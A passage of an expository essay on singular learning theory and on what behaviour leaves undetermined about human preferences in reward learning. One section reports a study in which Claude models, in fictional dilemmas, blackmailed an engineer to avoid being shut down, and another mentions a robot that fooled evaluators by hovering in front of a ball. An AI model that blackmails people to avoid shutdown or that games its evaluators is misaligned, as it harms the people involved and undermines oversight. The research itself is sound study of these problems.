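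This comparison is rough, since the estimates of λ depend on the sampling settings. The posterior also depends on the units of reward. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but moves the predicted switch from about 4,600 episodes to about 310. The theory therefore predicts the order of policies more firmly than their timing. As in the linear network, gradient descent could produce the same order for other reasons. If the plateaus are near saddle points, λ isn't defined there.

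When γ was 0.99 and α was 0.6 or 0.7, agents skipped the intermediate policy and went directly from the first to the third. With intermediate values of α, the agent learned to find the cheese if training continued. The misdirected goal persists only when the cheese is always in the corner, where the data do not specify the intended goal.

### What carries over to large models

Researchers can take some of these measurements in much larger networks. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) cites work that applied the local learning coefficient and susceptibilities to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model with 9 billion.

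Steering a large model is harder than measuring it. In the parentheses task, Wang and Murfet knew both rules in advance, had trained examples of each and could tell them apart with a simple test. In a large model, usually nobody has identified the undesirable solution. Calculating susceptibilities for the small language model also took about 500 times as much computation as training it, though Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models. They describe applications to alignment as prospective.

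Large models can also fit their training data without generalising well. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied fictional dilemmas in which some of Anthropic's Claude models had behaved badly, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses that avoided the bad behaviour. The rate of bad behaviour on the original dilemmas fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the training responses also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

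However, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits. Another data set, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, looked less like the test. With 3 million tokens (words or parts of words), it matched the best result from the test-like data, which had taken 28 times as many, and it also improved the audit scores. Kutasov and colleagues observed the same pattern in a released model. Training on artificial dilemmas brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved much more often than later models in situations far from its training.

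So two sets of training data can lead to equally good behaviour on one test and different behaviour elsewhere, as in the parentheses task. But Kutasov and colleagues did not measure λ, and simplicity does not obviously explain their result. "Behave ethically" seems a simpler rule than "behave ethically in situations like these", yet training on the dilemmas produced something closer to the narrow rule. The narrow rule may require a smaller change to an already trained model, but that is a different notion of simplicity from a low λ. Kutasov and colleagues propose instead that in situations safety training does not cover well enough, the model reverts to what it learned about AI systems from its original training text. In support, they found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

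### Whether testing is enough

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider the objection that alignment may not need a theory of generalisation. Machine learning reached its present abilities with almost no such theory. The Claude results bear on this objection because Kutasov and colleagues likewise found a better training method by trying many data sets and checking the results on tests unlike the training data. They say they don't fully understand why it works.

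Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that trial and error becomes dangerous when a technology operates far outside familiar conditions. Their example is the steam engine, which engineers improved by tinkering until higher pressures led to fatal accidents and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. However, some practical safety measures came decades before the theory. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* describes an 1817 boiler explosion in Norwich that killed ten people, after which a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. The reply is stronger for failures that no test reveals in advance, and Kutasov and colleagues accept that their tests cannot rule these out.

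A second objection is that the theory may be out of reach, and that effort would be better spent on safeguards and policy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues concede that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be unattainable. They answer the stronger claim that networks are wholly opaque by citing methods that have found interpretable structure inside large language models. It is less clear whether such methods can identify an unintended solution before it causes harm. The parentheses experiment succeeded partly because the researchers already had the excluded sequences that distinguish the two rules.

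## What behaviour leaves undetermined about preferences

Different explanations can also fit the same data when we try to infer what a person wants. An assistant acting for someone needs to know their goals, but often can observe little besides their behaviour. A standard description of a person has a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a reward function, which assigns numbers to outcomes according to how much the person wants them. A planner is the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. An ideal planner always picks the action with the highest expected total reward, but a real person's planner also includes habits, mistakes and false beliefs.

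Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the method to a 2000 paper by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, and note that economists independently developed nearly the same mathematics. The largest published application they know of used 110 million trips on Google Maps to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of suggested routes by 16 to 24 per cent. Economists want the reward function because it lets them predict behaviour in new circumstances. One team used it to estimate what would happen if Denmark cut its very high tax on new cars, although the tax had hardly varied before.

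Rescaling a hidden unit in a ReLU network changes the weights without changing any output, so it doesn't matter which of these equivalent settings training reaches. The choice between reward functions that predict the same observed behaviour can matter, because acting on one may lead to quite different behaviour from acting on another. In this respect, they resemble network settings that agree on the training inputs but disagree elsewhere.

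### How strongly and how reliably

Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between tea and coffee, and picks tea with probability

σ(βr) = 1/(1 + exp(−βr)).

Here r is the reward of tea minus the reward of coffee, and β measures how reliably the person pursues reward. When β is large, the person nearly always chooses the drink with the higher reward, even if the difference is small. When β = 0, the person chooses at random, whatever r is.

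If the person picks tea 73 per cent of the time, βr is about 1. The person may have a mild preference and moderate reliability (r = 1, β = 1), a strong preference that they pursue erratically (r = 10, β = 0.1), or a faint one that they pursue almost perfectly (r = 0.1, β = 10). The likelihood is the same for all three, and for every other point on the ridge βr = 1. If getting tea meant giving up 2 units of reward, an assistant should get it only in the second case.

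To find the posterior along the ridge, replace r with the product u = βr. For a fixed β, a small range du of the product corresponds to a range du/|β| of r, so the posterior in terms of β and u is proportional to

φ(β, u/β) × (1/|β|) × exp(−nL(u)).

The loss L depends only on u. At u = c, the last factor is therefore the same for every β, and the density of β along the ridge βr = c is proportional to

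φ(β, c/β) × 1/|β|.

This is the prior times 1/|β|. As on any ridge of equal likelihood, it doesn't depend on n, so observing more choices between tea and coffee determines the product more precisely but never separates its two factors. The learning coefficient doesn't separate them either, because it is ½ at every point of the ridge.

For example, suppose the prior is uniform, with β between 0 and 10 and r between −10 and 10. Once the data have fixed the product βr at 1, β has a median of 1, and half of its probability lies between 0.32 and 3.2. If the prior instead includes values of r up to 100, the median falls to 0.32.

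Even the direction of the preference depends on the prior. The point r = −1, β = −1 also gives 73 per cent, but it describes a person who prefers coffee and tends to choose what they like less. Under a standard Gaussian prior on both r and β, the probability that the person prefers coffee is one half, however often they choose tea. Assuming that β is positive rules out a person who tends to choose what they like less, but that assumption doesn't come from the data.

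For a person who picks tea exactly half the time, βr = 0, and the ridge becomes two crossing lines, the a²b² shape. The person is indifferent on the line r = 0, but on the line β = 0 they may care a great deal and be unable to act on it. More data do change the posterior here, but misleadingly, as it slowly concentrates around the crossing, where β and r are both small. With a uniform prior from −1 to 1 on each, the probability that r is within 0.1 of zero is 10 per cent at the start, 49 per cent after 10,000 evenly split choices and 66 per cent after a million. The figures would be the same if the person's true r were 0.8 and their β zero. An observer would therefore grow more confident that the person hardly cares, even though the choices give no evidence to distinguish indifference from an inability to act on a preference.

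Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, find the same ambiguity in two-player zero-sum games. They prove that recovering both the rewards and the players' randomness requires enough variety in the game's features, an overall reward scale fixed in advance, and players who do not choose uniformly at random. If the assumed scale is wrong by some factor, the estimate of the players' randomness is wrong by the same factor, but the relative sizes of the rewards are still correct. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) fixes the scale by requiring the weights on different aspects of the reward to be non-negative and sum to one.

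An assistant often needs to know only the relative sizes of a person's preferences. If the person also chooses between coffee and small sums of money, the two sets of choices show how much money tea is worth to them. But this works only if β is the same in both sets. Someone who is careless about drinks and careful about money would seem to value tea less than they do. According to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), standard methods still treat β as one fixed number for all feedback. Fitting β to the person doesn't always help either, because the formula may describe them badly. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that the fit fails for some simulated biases because every reward function seems to explain the behaviour equally well.

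### Potential shaping

When each action affects later choices, the reward function is ambiguous even if β is known. Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, and let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the factor by which each step of delay discounts a reward. Choose any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and define

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

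This change is called potential shaping. The potential added on arriving in a state cancels the potential subtracted on leaving it, so over a whole sequence of states only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every course of action from s₀ therefore changes in value by the same amount, and the preferred actions stay the same.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider an agent whose choices follow a many-option version of the formula above, with known β. They show that for any assignment of long-term values to the states, exactly one reward function produces both those values and the observed policy. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 unknown rewards. The policy contains only 300 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to one, so 100 remain free. If the observations are independent and cover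 every state, the learning coefficient is 150 at every reward function that fits. Internal model selection therefore doesn't favour any of these reward functions, and the choice among them depends on the prior.

One reward function in the set is the logarithm of the policy, scaled by β, so each action's reward reflects how often the person takes it. Rawat and Rust call this a trivial estimator because it fits any behaviour perfectly.

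Shaping is harmless as long as the assistant acts in the environment where it observed the person. It can do harm when the environment changes. Suppose a person faces two doors. The left one leads to a room with a prize worth 10 and the right one to an empty room, and γ is 0.9. Now shape the reward with a potential of 10 in the prize room and 0 everywhere else. Going through the left door then has a reward of 9, and being in the prize room has a reward of 0. If the learner stores these numbers by state and action, and someone later swaps the rooms, the totals are as follows:

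| Choice | Total under the true reward | Total under the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left door, prize on the left | 9 | 9 |
| Right door, prize on the left | 0 | 0 |
| Left door, prize on the right | 0 | 9 |
| Right door, prize on the right | 9 | 0 |

The two reward functions favour the same action before the swap and opposite actions after it. The shaped function attaches the prize's value to going left, much as the agent in the coin game learned to run right.

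Reapplying the shaping formula after the swap, with the potential tied to the room rather than the door, would give the correct advice. But the learner never saw anyone go through the right door and find the prize, so its data don't constrain the reward for that event.

In an experiment that Rawat and Rust recount, a simulated four-legged robot failed in the same way. One imitation method learned a reward that depended on how the robot's body moved during training, and the robot failed completely when the experimenters disabled two of its legs. A second method, which estimates the reward and the potential separately, let the robot develop a new crawling gait. The second method's guarantee holds only if actions have no random effects and the true reward depends only on the state.

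### Constants in reward models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, has an ambiguity of its own. People compare two answers, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x, and a reward model learns scores such that the probability of preferring y₁ is

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)).

Only the difference between the scores of answers to the same prompt matters, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Adding the same number to all of those scores leaves the differences unchanged, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this number can vary from prompt to prompt.

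The constant doesn't affect the choice among answers to one prompt, but it does affect comparisons of scores across prompts. For example, if a company shows users only answers that score above 5, which questions get an answer depends partly on constants that no comparison has tested.

The comparisons also don't show why people preferred an answer. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers evaluators who fall back on defaults when they don't pay full attention, such as a liking for concise answers or familiar formats. Scores can represent such a default perfectly, so a good fit doesn't show that the model has learned what people would prefer on reflection. Without further restrictions, a continuum of combinations of reward, attention and defaults explains the same comparisons. Unlike the constant for each prompt, this ambiguity can change which of two answers to the same prompt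 has the higher reward.

### Which ambiguities matter for which purpose

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, turn the distinction between harmless and harmful ambiguity into a test. A reward function is partially identifiable if even unlimited data narrow it down only to a set. The ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if every reward function in that set gives the same result for that purpose. Their results for three kinds of data, with β known where choices are noisy, include these:

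| Data | What remains undetermined | Enough to find a best policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy of an agent that chooses noisily | Potential shaping, and how a reward divides among the possible next states | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of all possible stretches of behaviour | Only the rewards of impossible events | Yes |
| Error-free comparisons of the same stretches | At least the scale, and in some environments almost everything except the order of the rewards | Not always |

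Noisy comparisons contain more information than perfect ones. If a person makes more mistakes when two options are close in value, the frequency of the mistakes reveals the size of the difference, whereas choices without errors reveal only which option is better. Suppose three outcomes have rewards of 0, 1 and 1.5, or of 0, 1 and 100. The order is the same in both cases, but an even gamble between the best and worst outcomes is worse than getting the middle outcome for sure in the first case, and far better in the second.

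This advantage holds only if β is known and mistakes follow the assumed formula exactly. If β is unknown, the frequency of mistakes determines only the product βr, so the scale of r is again undetermined. The scale doesn't affect which policy is best, but it matters when comparing one person's reward with another's or with a separately measured cost.

Behaviour is least informative about rewards in new environments. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when rewards can depend on the next state, behaviour determines only the average reward over the possible next states. A learned reward can therefore take any values wherever the new environment responds differently to an action. Their results also assume unlimited data and a correct model of how people choose, and they acknowledge that real demonstrations rarely fit such a model perfectly.

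### Observing several environments

One remedy in the two-door example is to swap the rooms and watch again. A person who wants the prize will now tend to go right, which rules out the shaped reward. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to an added constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in the two. Different discount factors can also be enough. If the environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies can produce large errors in the inferred reward.

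Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an observer who can design the environments. They show that if the agent acts optimally, a small number of well-chosen experiments recovers its reward as fully as possible. The reward's scale and zero point remain undetermined. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behaviour in every environment as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. The only other substantial ambiguity is that no experiment can rule out a constant reward, because it makes all behaviour optimal.

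The method assumes that the person wants the same things and plans the same way in every environment. A person who hasn't noticed that the rooms have swapped places will still go left, and an observer who overlooks this mistake will conclude that they like the left door. New environments also don't separate β from r, because doubling every reward and halving β leaves the person's behaviour unchanged in all of them.

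Economists often avoid experiments by assuming the reward of one action in each state. In a study of people reading serialised fiction, for example, the researchers set the reward for quitting to zero and could then work out the reward for reading on. Rawat and Rust warn that such an assumption is "far from innocuous", because a wrong assumption can fit the behaviour perfectly and still give wrong predictions for new policies.

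### Decisions under uncertainty

Difficult decisions can reveal more about a person's values than easy ones. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) uses the example of an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let q be the probability that the patient is having one, c the loss from treating a healthy patient, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat a sick one. Treating has an expected loss of c(1 − q) and not treating has an expected loss of (1 − c)q, so the best rule is to treat when q is at least c.

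If the doctor starts to treat when the probability of a heart attack is 20 per cent, then c is 0.2, so the doctor considers a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If every patient is clearly sick or clearly healthy, all doctors make the same decisions whatever their c, so we can't infer c from their decisions, however many we observe.

The number of decisions needed to estimate the threshold c depends on how many cases fall near it. When the probabilities q are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes about 740.

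The method also works for some imperfect doctors. If a doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate but makes the best possible use of them, an observer who knows both facts can still find c. An observer who doesn't know which measurements the doctor uses generally needs to see more decisions, and a further technical condition must hold. If the observer knows only that the doctor's decisions are close to the best possible, c can remain undetermined even with unlimited data.

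Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows the true probabilities and that the doctor minimises expected cost. A doctor who misjudges risk would mislead the observer. A doctor with c = 0.2 and accurate beliefs would treat every patient whose true risk is at least 20 per cent, but so would a doctor with c = 0.4 who thinks such risks are twice as high as they are.

### Modelling what the person believes

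Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to account for evaluators' false beliefs when inferring what they value. In one experiment they cite, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked as if the hand was holding it. Someone who knows what the evaluators believed can infer that they value grasping, not hovering.

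In the formal model, an evaluator judges behaviour by a list of features. The values the evaluator places on these features are unknown. The feedback on a piece of behaviour is the sum of these values, each weighted by how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present, so each observation gives one linear equation. The equations determine the values that matter if all their solutions give the same correct evaluation of every behaviour.

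One example concerns computer code with four relevant features: security vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The evaluator sees four pieces of code and doesn't notice that one contains a vulnerability. The believed strength of that feature is therefore zero in all four equations. The equations determine the values of the other three features but don't constrain the value of a vulnerability, so a reward function that favours vulnerable code fits the feedback as well as the true one does.

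A fifth piece of code, in which the evaluator does notice a vulnerability, supplies the missing equation and determines all four values. The evaluator still misses the flaw in the earlier piece, but this causes no error as long as the learner knows the evaluator missed it and attributes the feedback to what the evaluator saw.

The method therefore depends on knowing the evaluator's beliefs, at least approximately. Lang and Forré relax this requirement by using a broader model that can represent every combination of true values and feedback that the correct belief model allows. The learner can use this broader model in place of the correct one if the feedback leaves no ambiguity within it. They suggest building such models from large AI models, but describe the proposal as preliminary.

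Feedback alone does not determine which belief model is right. Lang and Forré point out that a model with a single feature, "goodness", can represent any true evaluation together with any feedback, if we can freely choose how much goodness the evaluator believes each observation contains. The information about beliefs must come from another source or from a prior over planners and rewards. A preference for simple explanations is the obvious candidate for that prior.

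## Whether a simplicity prior can identify the right preferences

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a preference for simple explanations is not enough to infer what a person wants. They prove that every behaviour fits many combinations of planner and reward, and that some useless combinations are about as short to describe as the behaviour itself. They also conjecture that the combination most people would consider reasonable is longer, and most of the dispute is about this conjecture.

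### The theorem

Let π be a person's policy, R a reward function and p a planner. The pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any reward function R and policy π, some planner ignores R and outputs π. Behaviour alone therefore puts no limit on what the person might want. This is dangerous for an assistant that has to act anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result of Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss. In a single choice between tea and coffee, with rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss is 2. An assistant that always picks tea could lose 2, and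 one that tosses a coin could lose 1 on average.

A complexity prior is the usual remedy for such problems, but here it has to contend with trivial pairs, which reproduce the behaviour without explaining it. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three of them:

| Planner | Reward | What an assistant would do with this reward |
|---|---|---|
| Follows π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Anything, since nothing matters |
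| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Whatever the person would have done, mistakes included |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Anything except what the person would have done |

The proof that these pairs are short, in the version that Mindermann and Armstrong published in 2018, compares them with an arbitrary compatible pair. Applying its planner to its reward gives π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the trivial pairs. If these conversions add at most c bits, then

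length of a trivial pair ≤ length of any compatible pair + c.

If c = 50, no account of the person can be more than 50 bits shorter than a trivial one. The theorem requires a programming language in which c is small. This excludes contrived languages, such as one in which the symbol "0" stands for the right pair.

A similar construction reverses the person's goals. Let −p be the planner that does with R what p does with −R. Then (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R), and their lengths differ by at most c. For example, a person who wants to be healthy and acts sensibly behaves exactly like one who wants to be ill and always chooses the wrong means.

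Other measures of simplicity have the same problem. Suppose the prior also penalises long computations. The planner that ignores rewards takes no longer to run than π itself. The planner that picks the highest reward would normally have to run π once for each available action, but it can include a shortcut that recognises a reward function built from π and runs π only once. Penalising only the planner or only the reward fails because one half of each trivial pair is almost empty. Requiring the two halves to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but combining one trivial pair in some situations with another in the rest would satisfy that rule.

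### The missing bits

The case for the conjecture starts from human error. A planner and reward together determine how far a person falls short of the ideal in every situation. This shortfall is constant for a trivial pair but varies in complicated ways for a realistic one. In one experiment, for example, people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. This effect, called anchoring, seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full description of human planning would have to include such details.

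Mindermann and Armstrong add that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, and people disagree about which choices between gambles are rational, sometimes changing their minds after hearing an argument. So any division of behaviour into goals and mistakes also contains information about whoever made it.

Armstrong illustrates the missing information with a chocolate auction. The winner pays the second-highest bid, so bidders do best to bid what the chocolate is worth to them. Before each sale, the announcer reads out an irrelevant number, either 60 or 0, and then describes the chocolate as "sweet" if it is milk and "sour" if it is dark. One bidder offers these amounts:

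| | Announcer says 60 | Announcer says 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Milk chocolate, "sweet" | €50 | €30 |
| Dark chocolate, "sour" | €40 | €20 |

The obvious explanation is that the bidder values milk chocolate at €40 and dark at €30, and that the number pushes each bid up or down by €10. But the bidder might also enjoy naming a price close to the number they have just heard, in which case the shift is part of the reward and not a mistake. They might even prefer dark chocolate, valuing it at €40 and milk at €30, if the word "sweet" adds €10 to a bid and "sour" subtracts €10. The effect of the words could likewise be a bias or a real change in enjoyment. This gives six explanations:

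| Preferred chocolate | Effect of the number | Effect of the words |
|---|---|---|
| Milk | Bias | None |
| Milk | Enjoyment | None |
| Dark | Bias | Bias |
| Dark | Enjoyment | Bias |
| Dark | Bias | Enjoyment |
| Dark | Enjoyment | Enjoyment |

Choosing among six possibilities takes log₂ 6 bits (about 2.6), and the bids provide none of them. The choice matters to an assistant that buys unlabelled chocolate, because the assistant should choose milk in the first two cases and dark in the other four.

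More experiments may not reveal whether a bidder is biased toward a number or enjoys bidding close to it. Suppose the bidder could choose the number. Someone who enjoys bidding close to it should choose 0, so they can enjoy bidding low. Someone who knows they are biased should choose their true valuation, which would remove the distortion. But a fully rational bidder who also had an odd taste for hearing their own valuation read out would make the same choice. Armstrong argues that this explanation looks contrived only because we already assume that people want money and don't have such tastes.

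### Whether the right pair could be the shortest

Daniel Kokotajlo objected in 2019 that the argument proves too much, because it would also apply to physics. The history of the universe results from applying laws to initial conditions, much as behaviour results from applying a planner to a reward. Physics also has trivial pairs, such as empty initial conditions with a law that lists every event. Yet few philosophers of science would conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

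Kokotajlo argues more specifically that the evidence for the conjecture shows only that the right pair is long, not that it is longer than the shortest program that generates the person's behaviour. That program might work by running the person's real planner on their real reward. If so, every trivial pair must contain this program plus a few extra instructions, which makes the right pair the shortest of all. The chocolate auction doesn't exclude this. Selecting one of six explanations takes 2.6 bits starting from the bids, but none if the shortest program for the bids already uses the right explanation.

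Armstrong replied that the right pair generates both the behaviour and a map of the person's mistakes, so it is at least as long as the shortest program that generates both. So it must be longer than a trivial pair unless some simple rule derives the mistakes from the behaviour. Kokotajlo answered that this assumes what Armstrong was trying to show, since the shortest program for the behaviour might already contain the map. Armstrong accepted that such a rule could exist, but thought the failure to find one was evidence against it.

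Armstrong also rejected the comparison with physics. He argued that physicists with unlimited data and computing power could predict everything and would have solved their problem, but an observer who could predict a person perfectly would still have to separate the person's goals from their mistakes. Kokotajlo countered that physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, which requires separating laws from initial conditions.

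Even if Kokotajlo is right, the inequality above means the right pair can be at most c bits shorter than a trivial one. With c = 20, the prior favours the right pair over any one trivial pair by at most about a million to one. These odds depend on the choice of programming language, and observing behaviour cannot improve them. If Kokotajlo is wrong and the right pair needs another 1,000 bits to describe human biases, the odds against it are 2^1000 to one. Averaging over all compatible pairs wouldn't solve this problem. A reward and its negation cancel if they have equal weight, so the assistant's decisions would depend on which of the two happened to be a few bits shorter.

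Kokotajlo still suspects that simplicity is not enough, but for a different reason. The shortest program that produces a person's behaviour may have many parts, none of which is obviously the planner or the reward. People would then have to debate which parts an assistant should respect and which it should try to improve on.

### The assumptions people share

People constantly infer what others want, and the others often agree with the inference. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to human observers too, so people must rely on shared assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. These normative assumptions, as they call them, are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

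In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong traces these assumptions to an instinct for empathy, which evolved together with human goals and people's ability to predict one another. Human observers therefore find it easy to attribute ordinary goals and weaknesses to someone, and doing so helps them predict that person. An observer without this instinct might find it simpler to treat everyone as fully rational. Armstrong concludes that a person's preferences are an interpretation of the person and not a fact about the world.

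One reader objected by comparing preferences to temperature. A scale can assign higher or lower numbers to hotter things, but which of two things is hotter is still a fact. Likewise, the reader argued, it is a fact that someone prefers happiness to agony, even if many reward functions are possible. The objection counts against Armstrong's conclusion about facts but not against the theorem, because agony is a mental state, and an observer who could detect it would have evidence beyond behaviour.

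A statement such as "I would exercise more if I were rational" is itself behaviour, so an observer can use it as evidence about the planner only by assuming that the speaker is honest and understands themselves.

Programmers often build normative assumptions into a system without noticing. Armstrong gives the example of a detector for clickbait, which people click on but don't really want to read. The programmers collect examples and adjust the system until its classifications look right to them, so the detector reflects their own judgement of what readers want. This works where people's judgements agree, but Armstrong expects it to generalise poorly to unusual situations.

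What an observer can learn about a person's preferences from their behaviour depends on what it assumes about how they choose. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best policy shrinks to zero over time, it can generally learn only the preferred action in each state. If it assumes that the person is more likely to choose better options, with probabilities given by a known formula, it can estimate the whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often the person visits each state.

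Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, cite a proof that when actions vary continuously, arbitrarily small errors in the assumed planner can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. They avoid assuming a planner by training a network to predict rewards from behaviour, using tasks whose rewards are already known. They prove that, with enough data, the predictions become as good as the behaviour allows. In simulated robot tasks, the method worked even with very poor demonstrations.

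The proof requires people to behave the same way in training and in use. The method also needs the right answers for its training tasks, which experimenters can supply when the task is to move a robot arm to a target. For a person's wider goals, someone would have to decide what the person really wanted in each training example, which again requires a normative assumption.

### Looking inside the agent

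The theorem assumes that the observer sees only behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to show what more an observer could learn from the process behind it. Alice holds a hand that only one other hand could beat, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, matching the bet so that the two compare hands. She may want to win money and believe that she has the better cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. In this situation the two rewards are exact opposites.

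Suppose Alice's decision comes from one of two short programs. The first estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The second estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Someone who could read Alice's program would know which of the two it was.

This works only if the variable labelled "chance of winning" really represents a chance of winning. Access to the brain would provide evidence that behaviour doesn't, but brains have no labels, so an observer would first have to work out what each pattern of activity represents.

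### Inferring values from other values

People's values also explain one another. De Font-Reaulx (2025) argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that this makes them much easier to predict than AI researchers often assume. For example, most people would hate to find a scorpion in their bedroom. Few have ever had a chance to show this, but anyone can infer it because people value their health.

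De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is the value of o for its own sake and the sum runs over the outcomes x that o affects. Impact(o, x) is the expected value from x if o happens, minus the expected value from x if o doesn't happen, both calculated from the person's own beliefs. Suppose Miriam assigns a value of −100 to having flu and 0 to avoiding it, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 10 to 4 per cent. If she doesn't care about vaccination for its own sake, its value to her is −4 − (−10), or 6. An observer can also reason backwards from the fact that she gets vaccinated to her dislike of flu. Standard methods might conclude instead that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself, and would then learn nothing about her attitude to flu.

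This structure gives some support to Kokotajlo's hypothesis. If a few basic values and a set of beliefs generate thousands of other values, a realistic pair could be much shorter than a list of everything the person wants. However, changing the sign of every basic value in the formula changes the sign of every V. The negated values are therefore just as consistent with each other, and the formula can't be used to tell which set is the person's own. It can extend known values to new cases, but the first known values must come from assumptions about how Miriam acts on her values and beliefs.

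De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an assistant should do about values that rest on false beliefs. If someone values smoking only because they think it is harmless, the formula describes both that value and the one they would have if better informed, but it does not determine which the assistant should serve.

### Baker's proposal

All these arguments measure simplicity by description length, whereas singular learning theory measures it by the volume of parameters. Garrett Baker hoped in 2023 that the theory could help align AI systems with human values. In *My hopes for alignment*, he calls Occam's razor, applied directly to behaviour, a "blunt instrument" and prefers a prior based on how brains represent values.

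Brains and AI systems both learn, so one theory might describe the values each ends up with. Baker sketches the theorem this would require. For two learners, Alice and Bob, each with a given architecture, reward and environment, the theorem would state when Bob comes to pursue roughly what Alice pursues. If Alice is a very ethical human, one could then work backwards to the reward and environment that would give an AI similar values.

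The sketch does not define "values" or say how similar the two sets must be. Baker explains why the definition matters in a dialogue with kave, *Singular learning theory and bridging from ML to brain emulations*. Two learners might behave alike even if one calculates which action best serves its goals and the other relies on many habits tied to particular situations. If both care about souls and then discover that souls don't exist, they may revise their values in quite different ways. Baker therefore wants the internal representations to match, not just the behaviour.

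The plan would require predicting which algorithms a network learns, understanding the corresponding algorithms in the brain, and designing training that makes the two match. Baker expects the first to be the easiest and thinks the second needs advances in whole brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a brain on a computer. In the dialogue, Baker gave an 80 to 95 per cent chance that the theory would provide useful insights about brains if it did so for neural networks. Baker based this estimate mostly on how well neural networks already predict data from brains.

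The theory also covered little of reinforcement learning, which resembles human learning more closely than prediction does. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* has since narrowed this gap with a free energy formula, but the formula takes the reward as given and describes which policy an agent learns, while Baker's theorem would have to describe the values that result. Baker also acknowledges that the theory works poorly when no parameter describes the data exactly, and may fail for systems that reflect on their own goals and influence their own training.

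### Breaking the tie by volume

One could use parameter volume more directly by fitting a singular model of planners and rewards to a person's behaviour and seeing which planner-reward pair the posterior favours. The argument below that this would not identify the right pair is an inference from the free energy formula. Neither Baker nor Armstrong and Mindermann make this claim.

Compatible pairs all have the same loss. On the ridge βr = 1 in the tea example, they also have the same λ, so more data never favour one pair over another. Where λ differs, the posterior gradually concentrates on the most degenerate pairs. Which pairs are most degenerate depends on how the modeller wrote the model.

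In the chocolate auction, the bidder might prefer milk, or might prefer dark and be misled by the words. A modeller could give each explanation its own region of parameter space, with equal prior weight. Each region also has a parameter for the effect of the wrapper's colour on the bids, which is in fact zero. The modeller could write this effect as u³ in the first region and as w in the second, with u and w uniform between −1 and 1. If the excess loss is the square of the effect, this parameter contributes 1/6 to λ in the first region and 1/2 in the second.

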